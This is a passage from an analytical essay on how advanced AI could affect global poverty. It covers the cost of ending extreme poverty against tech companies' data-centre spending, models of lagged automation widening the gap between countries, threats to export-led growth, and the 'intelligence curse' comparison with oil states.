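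The costs of ending hunger and poverty also overlap because families with more money can buy more food, so adding $93 billion to $304 billion would count some of the same help twice. Emergency aid costs less, but it is meant to help people through a crisis, not to end the poverty or war behind it. The World Food Programme (2026) plans to assist 91 million people in 2027 for just over $12 billion, or about $132 each.

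### Spending on AI and foreign aid

Four technology companies expect to make $720 to $740 billion in capital expenditure in 2026, according to company forecasts collected in October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centres and their equipment. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. Amazon and Alphabet confirmed their forecasts with their latest results. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total is nearly three times what the companies spent two years earlier.

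At $730 billion a year, the middle of that range, the companies invest about $61 billion a month. The $304 billion for cash transfers therefore equals five months of investment, the rough figure of $500 billion for the $3.00 line equals about eight months, and the $93 billion for hunger equals about six and a half weeks.

Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud computing business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it invested from July to September. But the total leaves out spending by every other company that invests in AI, including those in China. All four companies expect to keep investing heavily, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

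Foreign aid is much smaller and is shrinking. The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. After inflation, this was 23.1 percent less than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports that the United States caused three quarters of the drop by cutting its aid by 56.9 percent.

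Aid will probably fall by another 6.9 percent in 2026 (Otterstedt and De Fraia, *Aid is shrinking*, 2026). Aid to sub-Saharan Africa is expected to fall by 11.6 percent (RTP, *Ajuda ao Desenvolvimento deve cair este ano 6,9%*, 2026).

The transfers would cost 1.7 times as much as all the aid given in 2025. The money would have to be added to existing aid, because taking it from clinics or schools would hurt many of the people it was meant to help. If donors paid the full cost, total aid would rise to about $478 billion, or 0.71 percent of their national income, just above the long-standing international target of 0.7 percent, which Germany met in 2023.

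Poor countries could pay part of the cost but rarely all of it. In the 34 countries that Sahoo and colleagues studied, the programme would cost an average of 16 percent of national output. They compare this with a group of 18 countries whose tax revenue took about a century to grow by 17 percent of output.

### What the comparison proves

The transfers would cost 0.28 percent of world output, and the world spends about eight times as much on alcohol. That alone shows that the world could pay for them. The growth of AI investment suggests that money can also be found quickly. Companies found hundreds of billions of extra dollars within two years to build data centres, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for why governments haven't done more about poverty.

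Such comparisons need to cover the same period. UN News' *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending* (2025) compares the $93 billion that ending hunger would cost in one year with the $21.9 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces over ten years. The cost is about 4 percent of an average year's military spending.

Transfers would also have to continue every year. The companies' 2026 investment would pay for about two years and five months of them. A permanent fund would need about $6.1 trillion, assuming it earned 5 percent a year after inflation. That is more than eight years of investment at the 2026 rate. But AI companies have to keep spending too. About 65 percent of Alphabet's recent investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. It is therefore fair to compare one year of transfers with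 one year of AI investment, although one year's money would not end poverty permanently.

A more serious difference is that companies expect to get their money back. If Amazon spends $1 billion on a data centre, it hopes to earn more than that from customers, whereas its shareholders would get no return if it gave the money to poor families. The companies also have little spare cash. Over the past year, they had $62 billion left after paying for their investments, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Much of the money for data centres is available only because investors expect a profit.

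If the companies stopped building data centres, most of the money would probably go to shareholders or other investments. Governments could tax the four companies' investment, but raising $304 billion that way would require a rate of about 42 percent, and the companies would respond by investing less. A broader tax equal to 0.47 percent of output in OECD countries would raise the same amount more reliably. Rich countries could introduce this tax whether or not anyone built AI, so the AI companies are not the main obstacle to ending poverty.

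Sums this large would also affect exchange rates. To pay people in Malawi, a donor has to exchange dollars for kwacha, which raises the kwacha's value. A tea exporter who earns dollars then gets fewer kwacha for them and may have to dismiss workers. The transfers would also cost more, because each dollar would buy less food.

One study that Sahoo and colleagues cite found that when a central bank buys foreign currency worth 1 percent of national output, the country's currency loses 1.4 to 1.7 percent of its real value. If the effect worked equally well in reverse, an inflow worth 16 percent of output could raise a currency's value by about a quarter. The effect could be quite different at that scale, and would be smaller if people spent some of the money on imports. Prices barely rose in the Kenyan trial, but those transfers were too small a share of Kenya's economy to affect the exchange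 rate much.

The best defence of AI investment is that it might eventually pay for the transfers. If AI raised world output by 3 percent, a tenth of the gain would cover them. Someone who expects much faster growth could reasonably think that building AI will do more for poor people than giving the money away now. But the gains would pay for transfers only if someone shared them. A world economy growing by 3 percent a year already adds the cost of the transfers to its annual output about every five weeks, yet aid has fallen. Waiting also does nothing for people who are poor today, and the world can afford both AI investment and the transfers.

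Surveys suggest voters might support paying. In early 2026, Banerjee and colleagues questioned 14,150 people in 18 countries, and Sahoo and colleagues report the results. In the nine OECD countries surveyed, 73.5 percent supported a policy in which rich countries gave 0.5 percent of their output to governments in poor ones. Nearly as many supported giving the money directly to people. When asked to suppose that extreme poverty would end if everyone in rich countries gave 0.5 percent of their income, 59.5 percent said they would give that much.

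However, people can say this in a survey without having to pay anything. The survey included the United States, Germany, France and Britain, which together with Japan accounted for 93 percent of the fall in aid in 2025, according to a June briefing from the OECD (2026). Many voters may like the idea of helping but care more about other issues when they choose a government.

### A proposed national trial

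In *End of extreme poverty*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026) propose testing large transfers in one country before trying to pay for them everywhere. Their plan would cost about $1 billion a year for five years, while the four technology companies invest about $1 billion every twelve hours.

One or more very rich people would provide the money, and a willing government would help run the programme and perhaps contribute to it. The organisers would decide in advance what counted as success, and independent experts would advise them. They would study prices, exchange rates, how fairly officials choose recipients, and whether people gain more from regular payments or a single large one. Small trials can't be used to measure the effect on exchange rates, because a village doesn't have its own currency.

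The proposal implies that 5 to 10 million people would receive money. If 5 million did, each would get about 55 cents a day. That could lift many over the poverty line, because a dollar buys more in a poor country. If 10 million did, each would get only 27 cents a day, and many would probably remain poor. The organisers would therefore need to choose a small country or find more money.

Kharas and colleagues call this a "no-lose proposal", which is too strong, because the donors might otherwise have paid for vaccines or malaria treatment, and families could struggle if the payments stopped after five years. Several members of the group also have reasons to favour the idea. Faye runs GiveDirectly, and Blumenstock helped write the cost estimate the proposal relies on.

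Still, the whole trial would cost less than 2 percent as much as one year of global transfers, and it could reveal problems that would be very expensive to discover later. Its results would apply best to other peaceful countries with cooperative governments, so donors would learn little from a successful trial in Malawi about how to pay people safely in Sudan.

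## How advanced AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries

A poor country that grew fast enough could pay for its own cash transfers, and after a while few of its people would need them. AI might make such growth possible. But if it made rich countries grow much faster first, the gap between them and poor countries could widen enormously, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. In 1800, output per person in Mali was very roughly a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

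Rafael Latham-Proença, who wrote the post, makes grants at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving to help poorer countries catch up. He assumes that AI will greatly speed up growth in frontier economies, including China, and that other countries will get the same boost some years later. These two assumptions are enough to make the gap widen. He compares this to a cycle race in which the leader reaches the top of a hill thirty seconds before the next rider. As the leader speeds up on the way down, the distance between them grows, even though the second rider is still thirty seconds behind.

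### Why poorer countries would automate later

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a lorry, welding a joint or filing taxes. In the model, either people or machines do each task, and the economy needs all of them. Extra machines are therefore of limited use while people still do part of the work, just as a bakery that doubles its number of ovens but hires no more bakers won't sell twice as much bread.

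If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the number of machines raises output by 32 percent when machines do 40 percent of tasks, and by 87 percent when they do 90 percent. Once machines do everything, including building more machines, doubling them doubles output, and an economy can grow as fast as it can build machines. Growth therefore rises with the share of tasks that machines do.

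Latham-Proença assumes that a fully automated economy would grow by 18 percent a year, a figure he takes from a 2024 study by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their scenario, each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests 56 percent of its output, and 10 percent of the machines wear out each year. Growth is therefore 0.56 × 50 − 10, or 18 percent. Nobody knows how productive automated mines and factories would be, but *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, also concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically.

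A company automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it might replace a worker who costs $65,000, saving the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, it would replace a worker who costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. The gap in labor costs for the same amount of work is smaller than the gap in wages, because a worker in Malawi usually has worse equipment and gets less done in a day.

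Machines can also cost more to use in poor countries. Companies there pay higher interest on loans, and they often lack reliable electricity or engineers who can do repairs. As machines get cheaper, automating a task becomes worthwhile in the United States first and in Malawi some years later. The adoption lag is:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times more expensive relative to local labour in the poorer country than in the richer one, their cost must fall another tenfold before the same task is worth automating in the poorer country. A tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings, so if costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

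Ten years is also plausible given the history of other technologies. Latham-Proença relies on Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's study of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones took about eight. But once countries outside the West had new technologies, they used them only 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did, so he adds a few years.

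### How wide the gap could become

To measure the effect of the lag, Latham-Proença compares two versions of the same developing country, one that automates at the same time as the frontier economies and one that starts ten years later. He assumes that full automation takes 15 years. In his model, it raises growth in frontier economies from 2 to 18 percent a year.

After 25 years, the early version has had 15 years in which the boost was rising and ten years of the full boost. The late version has had only the 15 years in which it was rising. It has therefore missed ten years of the full boost, and with continuous compounding the early version is richer by this factor:

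gap = exp(boost × lag) = exp(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

From then on both versions grow at the same rate, so the gap stops widening.

The gap is much smaller if machines take over only some of the work people do now. The table shows results for a ten-year lag. The last two columns follow from his equations and apply to the average person in low- and middle-income countries outside China, who starts with an income of $4,200 a year.

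| Human tasks automated | Final growth in frontier economies | Boost | Gap | Income after 25 years, with the lag | Income after 25 years, with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 18 percent | 16 points | 5.0 times | $21,800 | $107,700 |
| 75 percent | 12.1 percent | 10.1 points | 2.7 times | $15,300 | $42,000 |
| 50 percent | 7.7 percent | 5.7 points | 1.8 times | $11,600 | $20,500 |

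Automating half the tasks gives less than half the boost, because the last human tasks hold growth back the most.

Without a boost from AI, the same person's income would reach about $7,800. Poorer countries therefore gain from AI in every row of the table, even with the lag, and they end up richest in the row where the gap is widest. Someone who cares mainly about ending poverty could prefer full automation with a fivefold gap to partial automation with a smaller one.

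The lag could still keep people in extreme poverty for years longer. Suppose poor people's consumption grew as fast as average income. Someone on $1.95 a day would reach the extreme poverty line of $3.00 after about nine years with no lag, 15 years with the lag, and 17 years without AI. Someone on $1.00 a day would need about 13, 22 and 44 years in the same three cases. AI that arrives late does little for the first person, because ordinary growth would have lifted them over the line about two years later.

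These figures assume ordinary growth of 2.5 percent a year. That is too optimistic for sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person fell by 0.3 percent a year from 2016 to 2024. If that decline continued, the person on $1.95 would never reach $3.00 without AI. With AI, they would reach it after about 11 years if there were no lag, and after about 21 years with the lag.

Coefficient Giving puts the total income lost to the lag at about $1.2 quadrillion in today's money, or 11 years of current world output. Latham-Proença calls his central estimate "too fragile for a literal bet", and it depends heavily on his assumptions. For example, if machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag would shrink to five years and the final gap to about 2.2 times. Very fast progress in robotics could therefore leave poor countries less far behind than slower progress would.

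The model could also underestimate the gap. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Access to electricity is still incomplete in much of the world, generations after rich countries installed it. If Mali eventually automated only half as much as the United States, its boost would be smaller as well as later, and the gap would keep growing. Latham-Proença agrees that this is possible and says he left it out to keep the model simple.

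### Four futures after the first 25 years

The model has little to say about what happens once both groups of countries have automated, so Latham-Proença describes four possibilities:

- **Plateau:** growth stays high everywhere, and the gap stays at about five times.
- **Fade:** the boost is temporary. Poorer countries are still getting theirs after frontier economies have slowed down, so the gap closes.
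- **Singularity:** growth in frontier economies keeps speeding up, and the gap keeps widening.
- **Convergence:** poorer countries grow faster than frontier economies and catch up while growth is still high everywhere.

Only the convergence scenario supports the view some people who expect powerful AI hold, that the gap won't matter because poor countries will soon catch up. The gap also closes if the boost fades, but only after many years in which people are much poorer than they need to be and some die of that poverty. The singularity scenario is the hardest to judge because it could produce so much that income differences stop mattering, or it could let the countries that are ahead take permanent control.

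Latham-Proença thinks poor countries would catch up with rich ones only if growth came mostly from ideas that anyone can copy. A Malawian seed company can copy a better way of breeding maize for almost nothing, but it has to pay for a self-driving tractor and wait for it to be shipped. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, also find that companies in poorer countries can in principle adopt foreign techniques quickly, but are held back by low "absorptive capacity", meaning a limited ability to put new technology to use.

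### Losing exports

Manufacturing for export has been the main way for poor countries to become rich. Hanney and Kim (2026) point out in *Tomorrow's AI Won't Meet Today's World* that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all did it. A country with low wages would begin with simple goods such as clothes, then use the money and experience to make more complicated ones.

Robots could stop poor countries from growing richer through factory exports. Suppose it costs $1.00 to sew a shirt in Ethiopia and $0.50 to ship it to Europe. If a robot in Europe can sew it for $1.40, the Ethiopian factory loses the order. Its workers could win it back by taking a pay cut, but only until robots got cheaper again.

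Latham-Proença's second post on the subject, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026), explains why losing exports would harm a country beyond the loss of factory jobs. Exports earn the dollars a country needs to buy foreign machines. They also force companies to satisfy demanding foreign customers and give those companies a much larger market than they have at home. He describes his scenario as close to the worst case, but thinks growth through exports would probably stop working for most countries.

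Selling services abroad looks even less promising. Tadepalli thinks AI has already ended the prospect of growing rich through call centres and legal paperwork, as India and the Philippines partly did. He adds that this was never realistic for most countries. The economist Dani Rodrik wants poor countries to develop services for their own people instead, such as transport and shops. AI threatens these less, but transport companies have less to carry in a country with few factories.

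Most of this has not happened yet. Hanney and Kim question how much work AI has displaced in developing countries, and argue that workers, companies and governments will adapt. Job advertisements so far suggest the losses are concentrated in a few kinds of office work. But factories take years to pay for themselves, so investors could stop building them in Ethiopia well before the country loses its first orders to robots.

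Some exports could grow, because robots and data centres need copper, cobalt and other minerals, and tourists might still want to visit beaches in person. But mines usually employ few people, and many of the minerals are in fragile states. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* warns that rising demand could cause resource curses there, in which mineral wealth leaves most people no better off.

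### How AI could make some countries poorer

In Latham-Proença's model, AI makes every country richer, but the model leaves out trade. Through trade, AI could make a whole country poorer than it was before. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how this could happen to countries whose main exports depend on cheap labour or natural resources.

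Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and workers receive 60 percent of it. New machines raise output to $112 trillion but cut workers' share to 50 percent. Workers' total income then falls from $60 trillion to $56 trillion, even though the world is richer. At a 50 percent share, they gain only if output rises by more than 20 percent.

Within one country, the government could tax the owners of the machines and compensate the workers they replace. But if the workers are in Bangladesh and the owners are in California, Bangladesh can't tax the owners, and the United States has little political reason to tax them for Bangladesh's benefit.

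In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, world output is K^α × L^(1 − α), where α is the share of income that goes to capital, and automation raises α. A small increase in α lowers wages if the amount of capital per worker, K/L, is less than e^(1/(1 − α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4. At that α, wages fall if K/L is 3, as in the $100 trillion example, but rise if it is 10, because automation then increases output enough to make up for workers' smaller share.

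The harm to workers might be temporary. Higher profits give people a reason to build more machines, and if labor is the only thing that remains scarce, wages eventually rise above their old level. But land and minerals are scarce too. If production needs a lot of them, their owners could take all the gains, leaving workers permanently worse off.

A country that sells clothes and buys food would be most at risk. If many of its people were already close to subsistence, a fall in the price of clothes could leave them unable to buy enough to eat. Oil exporters could suffer similarly if AI helped the rest of the world use less oil. A family that grows its own food and sells little would probably lose much less. Korinek and Stiglitz expect China to be among the winners, because it no longer relies so heavily on cheap labour.

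In the model in a 2020 IMF paper, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, better robots also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because the rich country benefits more from them. The model makes very few assumptions. The two countries differ only in how productive they are, and robots can do nearly all the work that people do.

### Investment, interest rates and debt

Money would tend to go where automated factories earned the most. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents a year and loses 10 cents to wear, so its owner earns 40 percent a year. A Kenyan with savings could earn a high return by investing them in the United States, but a Kenyan company or government that wanted to borrow those savings would then have to offer a similar return.

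Latham-Proença says that capital would "flow uphill", from poor countries to rich ones. This would happen only if investments in machines earned lower returns in poor countries. An automated factory near Nairobi that returned 40 percent would attract many investors, but power cuts and a lack of repair shops would lower its profits. A rural school could never earn such a return, however much good it did.

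He describes the result as a poverty trap. A country that can't export or borrow cheaply can't buy many machines, so it produces little and has even less to invest the next year. Its people would still get free chatbots and better medicines, and its richest citizens would make money from foreign shares. But most people would stay in badly paid jobs that use little technology.

Higher interest rates could hurt poor countries much sooner. Tadepalli worries that investment in AI will push rates up around the world and that governments already struggling with their debts will default. Suppose a government owes 60 percent of national output and collects 15 percent in taxes. If its average interest rate rises by three percentage points, its annual interest payments grow by 1.8 percent of output, or 12 percent of its tax revenue. Payments would rise over several years because old loans usually keep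 their old rates, but the money would eventually have to come from things like clinics and cash transfers.

Tadepalli admits he struggles to understand international macroeconomics. I think the danger is plausible for heavily indebted countries even if AI never causes very fast growth, since companies could borrow huge sums to build data centres that prove unprofitable. Debt also limits how governments can respond. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* notes that many governments have little money to subsidise an AI industry, though they could still make it easier for businesses to use AI.

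### Office work, physical work and who owns AI

AI can already do a lot of office work, but robots are much less capable. This favours rich countries at first, because more of their output comes from work such as banking, law and software. Most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo work in agriculture, and the country lacks roads, lorries and houses. Latham-Proença writes that the country would still be extremely poor even if AI gave it excellent lawyers and consultants.

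However, AI that replaced only office workers could narrow the wage gap between rich and poor countries. *What will AI do to global inequality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a standard theory of trade to a rich North with many educated workers and a poor South with few. If AI can do educated workers' jobs, their wages fall. Less educated workers' wages rise, because their labour is still scarce and cheap AI makes it more valuable. Since the South has more of these workers, average wages in the two regions move closer together.

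The income gap between North and South still widens, because most of the profits from AI go to its owners. The essay assumes that the North owns 80 percent of AI. For AI not to widen the gap, the South would have to own about two thirds of it, and the South now owns only a few percent. But in this model the South does not become poorer, and probably becomes richer.

The result depends on AI companies keeping large profits. If they competed so hard that the price of AI fell to little more than the cost of electricity, most of the gains would go to the people who used it. In the model, education accounts for the whole gap between rich and poor countries, but it actually explains only about half of it.

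The essay's conclusion about ownership casts doubt on Amodei's suggestion of building data centres in Africa. A foreign owner pays the host country for land and electricity, but the profits from the chips and models go abroad. Poor countries could buy shares in AI companies instead. Latham-Proença would rather they helped their own companies buy robots, which would also raise production at home. Unlike robots, shares don't need roads or repair shops, and a government could use the dividends for cash transfers. The poorest countries don't have the money for either plan.

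Latham-Proença concedes that his main argument matters much less if AI can't do most physical work. Poor countries could then specialise in that work, and they have plenty of young people to do it. So the danger of a fivefold gap depends on cheap, capable robots, and we can't infer much about those from today's chatbots.

### Whether growth would be that fast

Many economists don't expect anything close to 18 percent growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving extremely quickly, but call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, which would roughly double output in 15 years.

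They argue that explosive growth would require several things to happen at once. Companies would have to automate almost everything quickly, including physical work. People would have to keep spending most of their money on what machines make, rather than on scarce things such as live performances or human care. AI would have to automate research without also causing cyberattacks that destroyed much of the gain. Someone would also have to buy all the extra output. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that heavy investment in automation could leave consumers with such a small share of the economy that AI companies would earn too little to keep innovating.

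Moll and Imas have bet that output per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Latham-Proença answers that people who expected a lot from AI have been more accurate over the past five years than the sceptics. Their record is a good reason to take his scenario seriously, but their accurate predictions were mostly about what AI could do, and Moll and Imas already agree with them about that.

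With growth of 4.5 percent, the boost would be 2.5 percentage points. A ten-year lag would then leave a poorer country's income about 22 percent lower than if it had automated immediately. A country with good policies could easily outgrow this loss. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for this decade, developing economies still grow faster than advanced ones, although the difference is smaller per person because their populations also grow faster. AI would then mostly slow their catch-up rather than reverse it.

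The gains would also be small. In a high-adoption IMF scenario cited by Coefficient Giving, AI would add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. For someone living on $1.95 a day, a 4 percent increase would be worth about eight cents a day.

### Phones, chatbots and cheap imports

Some technologies do spread quickly in poor countries. Mobile phones became common among fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, because they let the fishermen call several markets before deciding where to land their catch. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper by Imam and Temple (2026), gives this as an example of a technology that solved a specific local problem. Chatbots need no new factories, and anyone with a suitable phone can use the latest ones within days of their release.

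People can own a device without using it to produce more. Latham-Proença, for example, has a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. IMF researchers analysed data from Windows computers and found that people in poorer countries use chatbots much less than people in richer countries. Smartphones, which are far cheaper than robots, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

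AI might shorten the lag by replacing scarce experts. A Nigerian company that can't find enough chemical engineers might run a plant with advice from AI, though the plant would still need equipment, raw materials and reliable power. Strict regulation in rich countries could also give poor ones time to catch up, but Latham-Proença doubts that it will, because the United States, China and Europe are competing to develop AI.

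Cheap imports are a stronger objection. If robots in China make solar panels and medicines for almost nothing, people in Malawi could live much better even if their country produced little more than it does today. Income would then be a poor measure of how far behind they were, because a pill that cured malaria, for example, would be worth far more to a family than its price.

Latham-Proença replies that people still need money to buy imports. Like a family that sells maize, a country gains little from lower prices if what it sells gets cheaper too. If the price of a tractor falls from $50,000 to $10,000, a country that earns $1 billion a year from coffee can buy 100,000 tractors instead of 20,000. But a country that earns $1 billion a year from clothes gains nothing if robots also cut the price of clothes to a fifth.

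### Buying robots instead of building skills

The most hopeful reply is Tadepalli's preferred strategy, in which poor countries buy machines that already contain the skills they lack. Imam and Temple provide some evidence that this could be faster than relying on education. They divided countries into quarters by capital per worker, by workers' education, and by how productively each country combined the two. Using 1,097 five-year periods, they estimated that a country takes an average of 16 years to leave the bottom quarter for capital, 32 for education and 44 for productivity.

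Capital is therefore the easiest of the three to acquire, but poor countries have often bought machines without becoming much more productive. Early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa often stood idle because farmers lacked fuel, credit or anyone to repair them. Countries with below-average education took about 79 years to leave the bottom quarter for productivity, compared with 28 years for the others. This doesn't prove that education caused the difference, since better-educated countries also tend to have better roads, banks and governments.

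Advanced robots might avoid the problem that stopped the tractors. Machines that could diagnose their own faults and repair other machines would need fewer local mechanics, and solar-powered ones would need no fuel deliveries. None of the countries that Imam and Temple studied had machines like that, so the past may be a poor guide. But someone would still have to pay for the robots, and farmers who can't get a bank loan for an ordinary tractor probably couldn't get one for a self-driving tractor either.

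## What happens to poor people if their labour is no longer needed

A country could buy thousands of robots and still have many poor people, if a few owners or officials kept what the robots produced. Employers and rulers who need workers have to give them something, because workers can strike, leave or stop paying taxes. Some writers fear that workers would lose this bargaining power if machines did nearly all the work, and would then stay poor however fast the economy grew.

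### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and roads and keep its courts fair.

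Suppose it costs a government $2,000 to send a girl to school, and the better job she gets brings in $5,000 more tax over her life. The government gains $3,000 whether or not it cares about her. If a machine takes the job, the government collects no extra tax and loses $2,000 by sending her to school.

"The Intelligence Curse", by Drago and Laine, takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, by their figure, yet 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine argue that AI resembles oil because it takes a lot of capital, a few companies and governments will probably control it, and it could bring in money without employing many people.

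Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs soldiers and civil servants, but AI could replace them too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. They argue that a government with no use for educated workers would have no reason to pay human teachers, even if parents always prefer them.

Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of the Saudi government's, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. But Norwegians are among the best-off people in the world, so the source of a government's money can't be the whole explanation.

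### What happened in oil-rich states

No country has yet stopped needing workers, but researchers can study governments that live on oil, which have treated their people very differently from one another. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, kept the same autocrat for decades, and had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people are still very poor. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, therefore wrongly counts Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

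Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil money prefer to keep it, but share it when an organised movement threatens to overthrow the central government. To test this, they compared oil states that had faced such a movement with weighted averages of countries that hadn't. Over the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and access to health care was more equal. Similar movements had no consistent benefit in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to hand out. Separatist movements had no consistent benefit either, perhaps because schools and clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own country.

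The enrolment result rests on only nine oil states, and the pattern held for left-wing movements but not for the few others. Still, it supports Drago and Laine's view that rulers help people they fear. They expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make rebellion hopeless. If that happened, rulers would have less to fear from their people and no need to build schools for them. But rebels could use drones too, so this outcome is far from certain.

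Oil has a clearer effect on how long autocrats stay in power. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews dozens of studies, most of which link oil to longer-lasting autocracies. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960. A common explanation is that rulers with oil money don't need to tax people, and people who pay less tax demand less in return. In an experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, prompting people to think about taxes made them monitor officials more closely, but prompting them to think about windfall income did not. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, the government could abolish income tax, and voters might care less about how it spent the money.

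The link between oil and autocracy is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found that the link disappeared or reversed. Ross and a colleague replied that it began only around 1980, after governments had taken over foreign oil companies and could keep the profits. If they are right, oil's effect depends largely on who receives the money. A study of five former Soviet oil states likewise found that oil weakened public institutions only where the government dominated the industry. The leading AI companies are private, so the comparison with state oil companies may be a poor guide unless governments take those companies over.

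### Votes, pensions and foreign aid

The evidence that oil harms existing democracies is much weaker. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it can destroy democracies in poorer countries. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada industrialised partly on income from natural resources and stayed democratic throughout. Oil also arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

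Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption when it discovered oil, and its national fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. A LessWrong reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. The objection is fair, since the Congo also had two devastating wars.

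People who don't work can still have political power. Pensioners pay less tax than workers, yet rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because pensioners vote. A whole population living on public payments could in principle protect itself the same way, as long as elections stayed free. But the owners of AI companies would have a lot of money to spend on influencing those elections.

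Some help is also altruistic. People in Malawi pay no taxes to Germany and can't vote there, yet Germany sends aid to poor countries. But aid is a tiny share of the main donors' income, and some of it is given for diplomatic or commercial reasons, so donors may not give much when they have little to gain.

### Why poor countries may be in more danger

Tadepalli thinks the danger is greatest in poor countries. He imagines a fifteenth-century autocrat who can't treat his peasants too badly because he needs them to farm. If he had farms that ran themselves, he might be more willing to jail them. Tadepalli is fairly confident that the United States will share enough of AI's gains, because democratic norms are strong in rich countries, but he fears "a total impoverishment of the citizenry" in the poorest ones.

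But the autocrat in this story gets his machines for free. A government that couldn't afford robots would still need its farmers, so the curse might reach Malawi long after it reached richer countries. In the meantime, if foreign robots took over Malawi's export industries, its government would lose tax revenue without gaining any income from AI, and might be unable to help people even if it wanted to.

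Extremely poor people already pay little tax. A government that spends money on a family that eats most of the maize it grows gets little of it back, yet most poor countries build village schools and have some kind of cash transfer programme. Their governments may want votes, hope that the children will earn more than their parents, or simply care, and foreign donors often pay part of the cost. Drago and Laine's argument therefore applies better to a garment worker in Bangladesh than to a subsistence farmer. The farmer's family would still lose the chance for a child to leave for a better job.

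The farmer could also lose the land. Suppose a village pays $1,000 a year in taxes and a foreign company offers the government $50,000 a year to farm the same fields with robots. If farming still needed workers, the company would have to hire some villagers. With robots, it would want the fields empty, and officials who didn't fear the villagers would have a strong reason to evict them. Secure land rights might then protect the family better than a small cash transfer.

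### Bypassed instead of exploited

AI could make poor people worse off before it can do their jobs. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) calls someone economically invisible if the systems that decide on loans, insurance, contracts and government help can't reliably check who they are, what they sell or how risky they are. Lechuga López and Lara hypothesise that as AI runs more of these systems, it will favour people with standard digital records and shut out many informal workers and small producers in poor countries.

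For example, a woman who sells tomatoes for cash in Lagos has no sales records to show a lender. If an AI system rejects her loan application, she can't expand her stall, so she still has no records when she applies again the next year. A neighbour who takes payments by phone gets the loan, and the gap between them widens.

Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures:

- **Location stops mattering:** anyone can get expert advice, education and health care cheaply, wherever they live.
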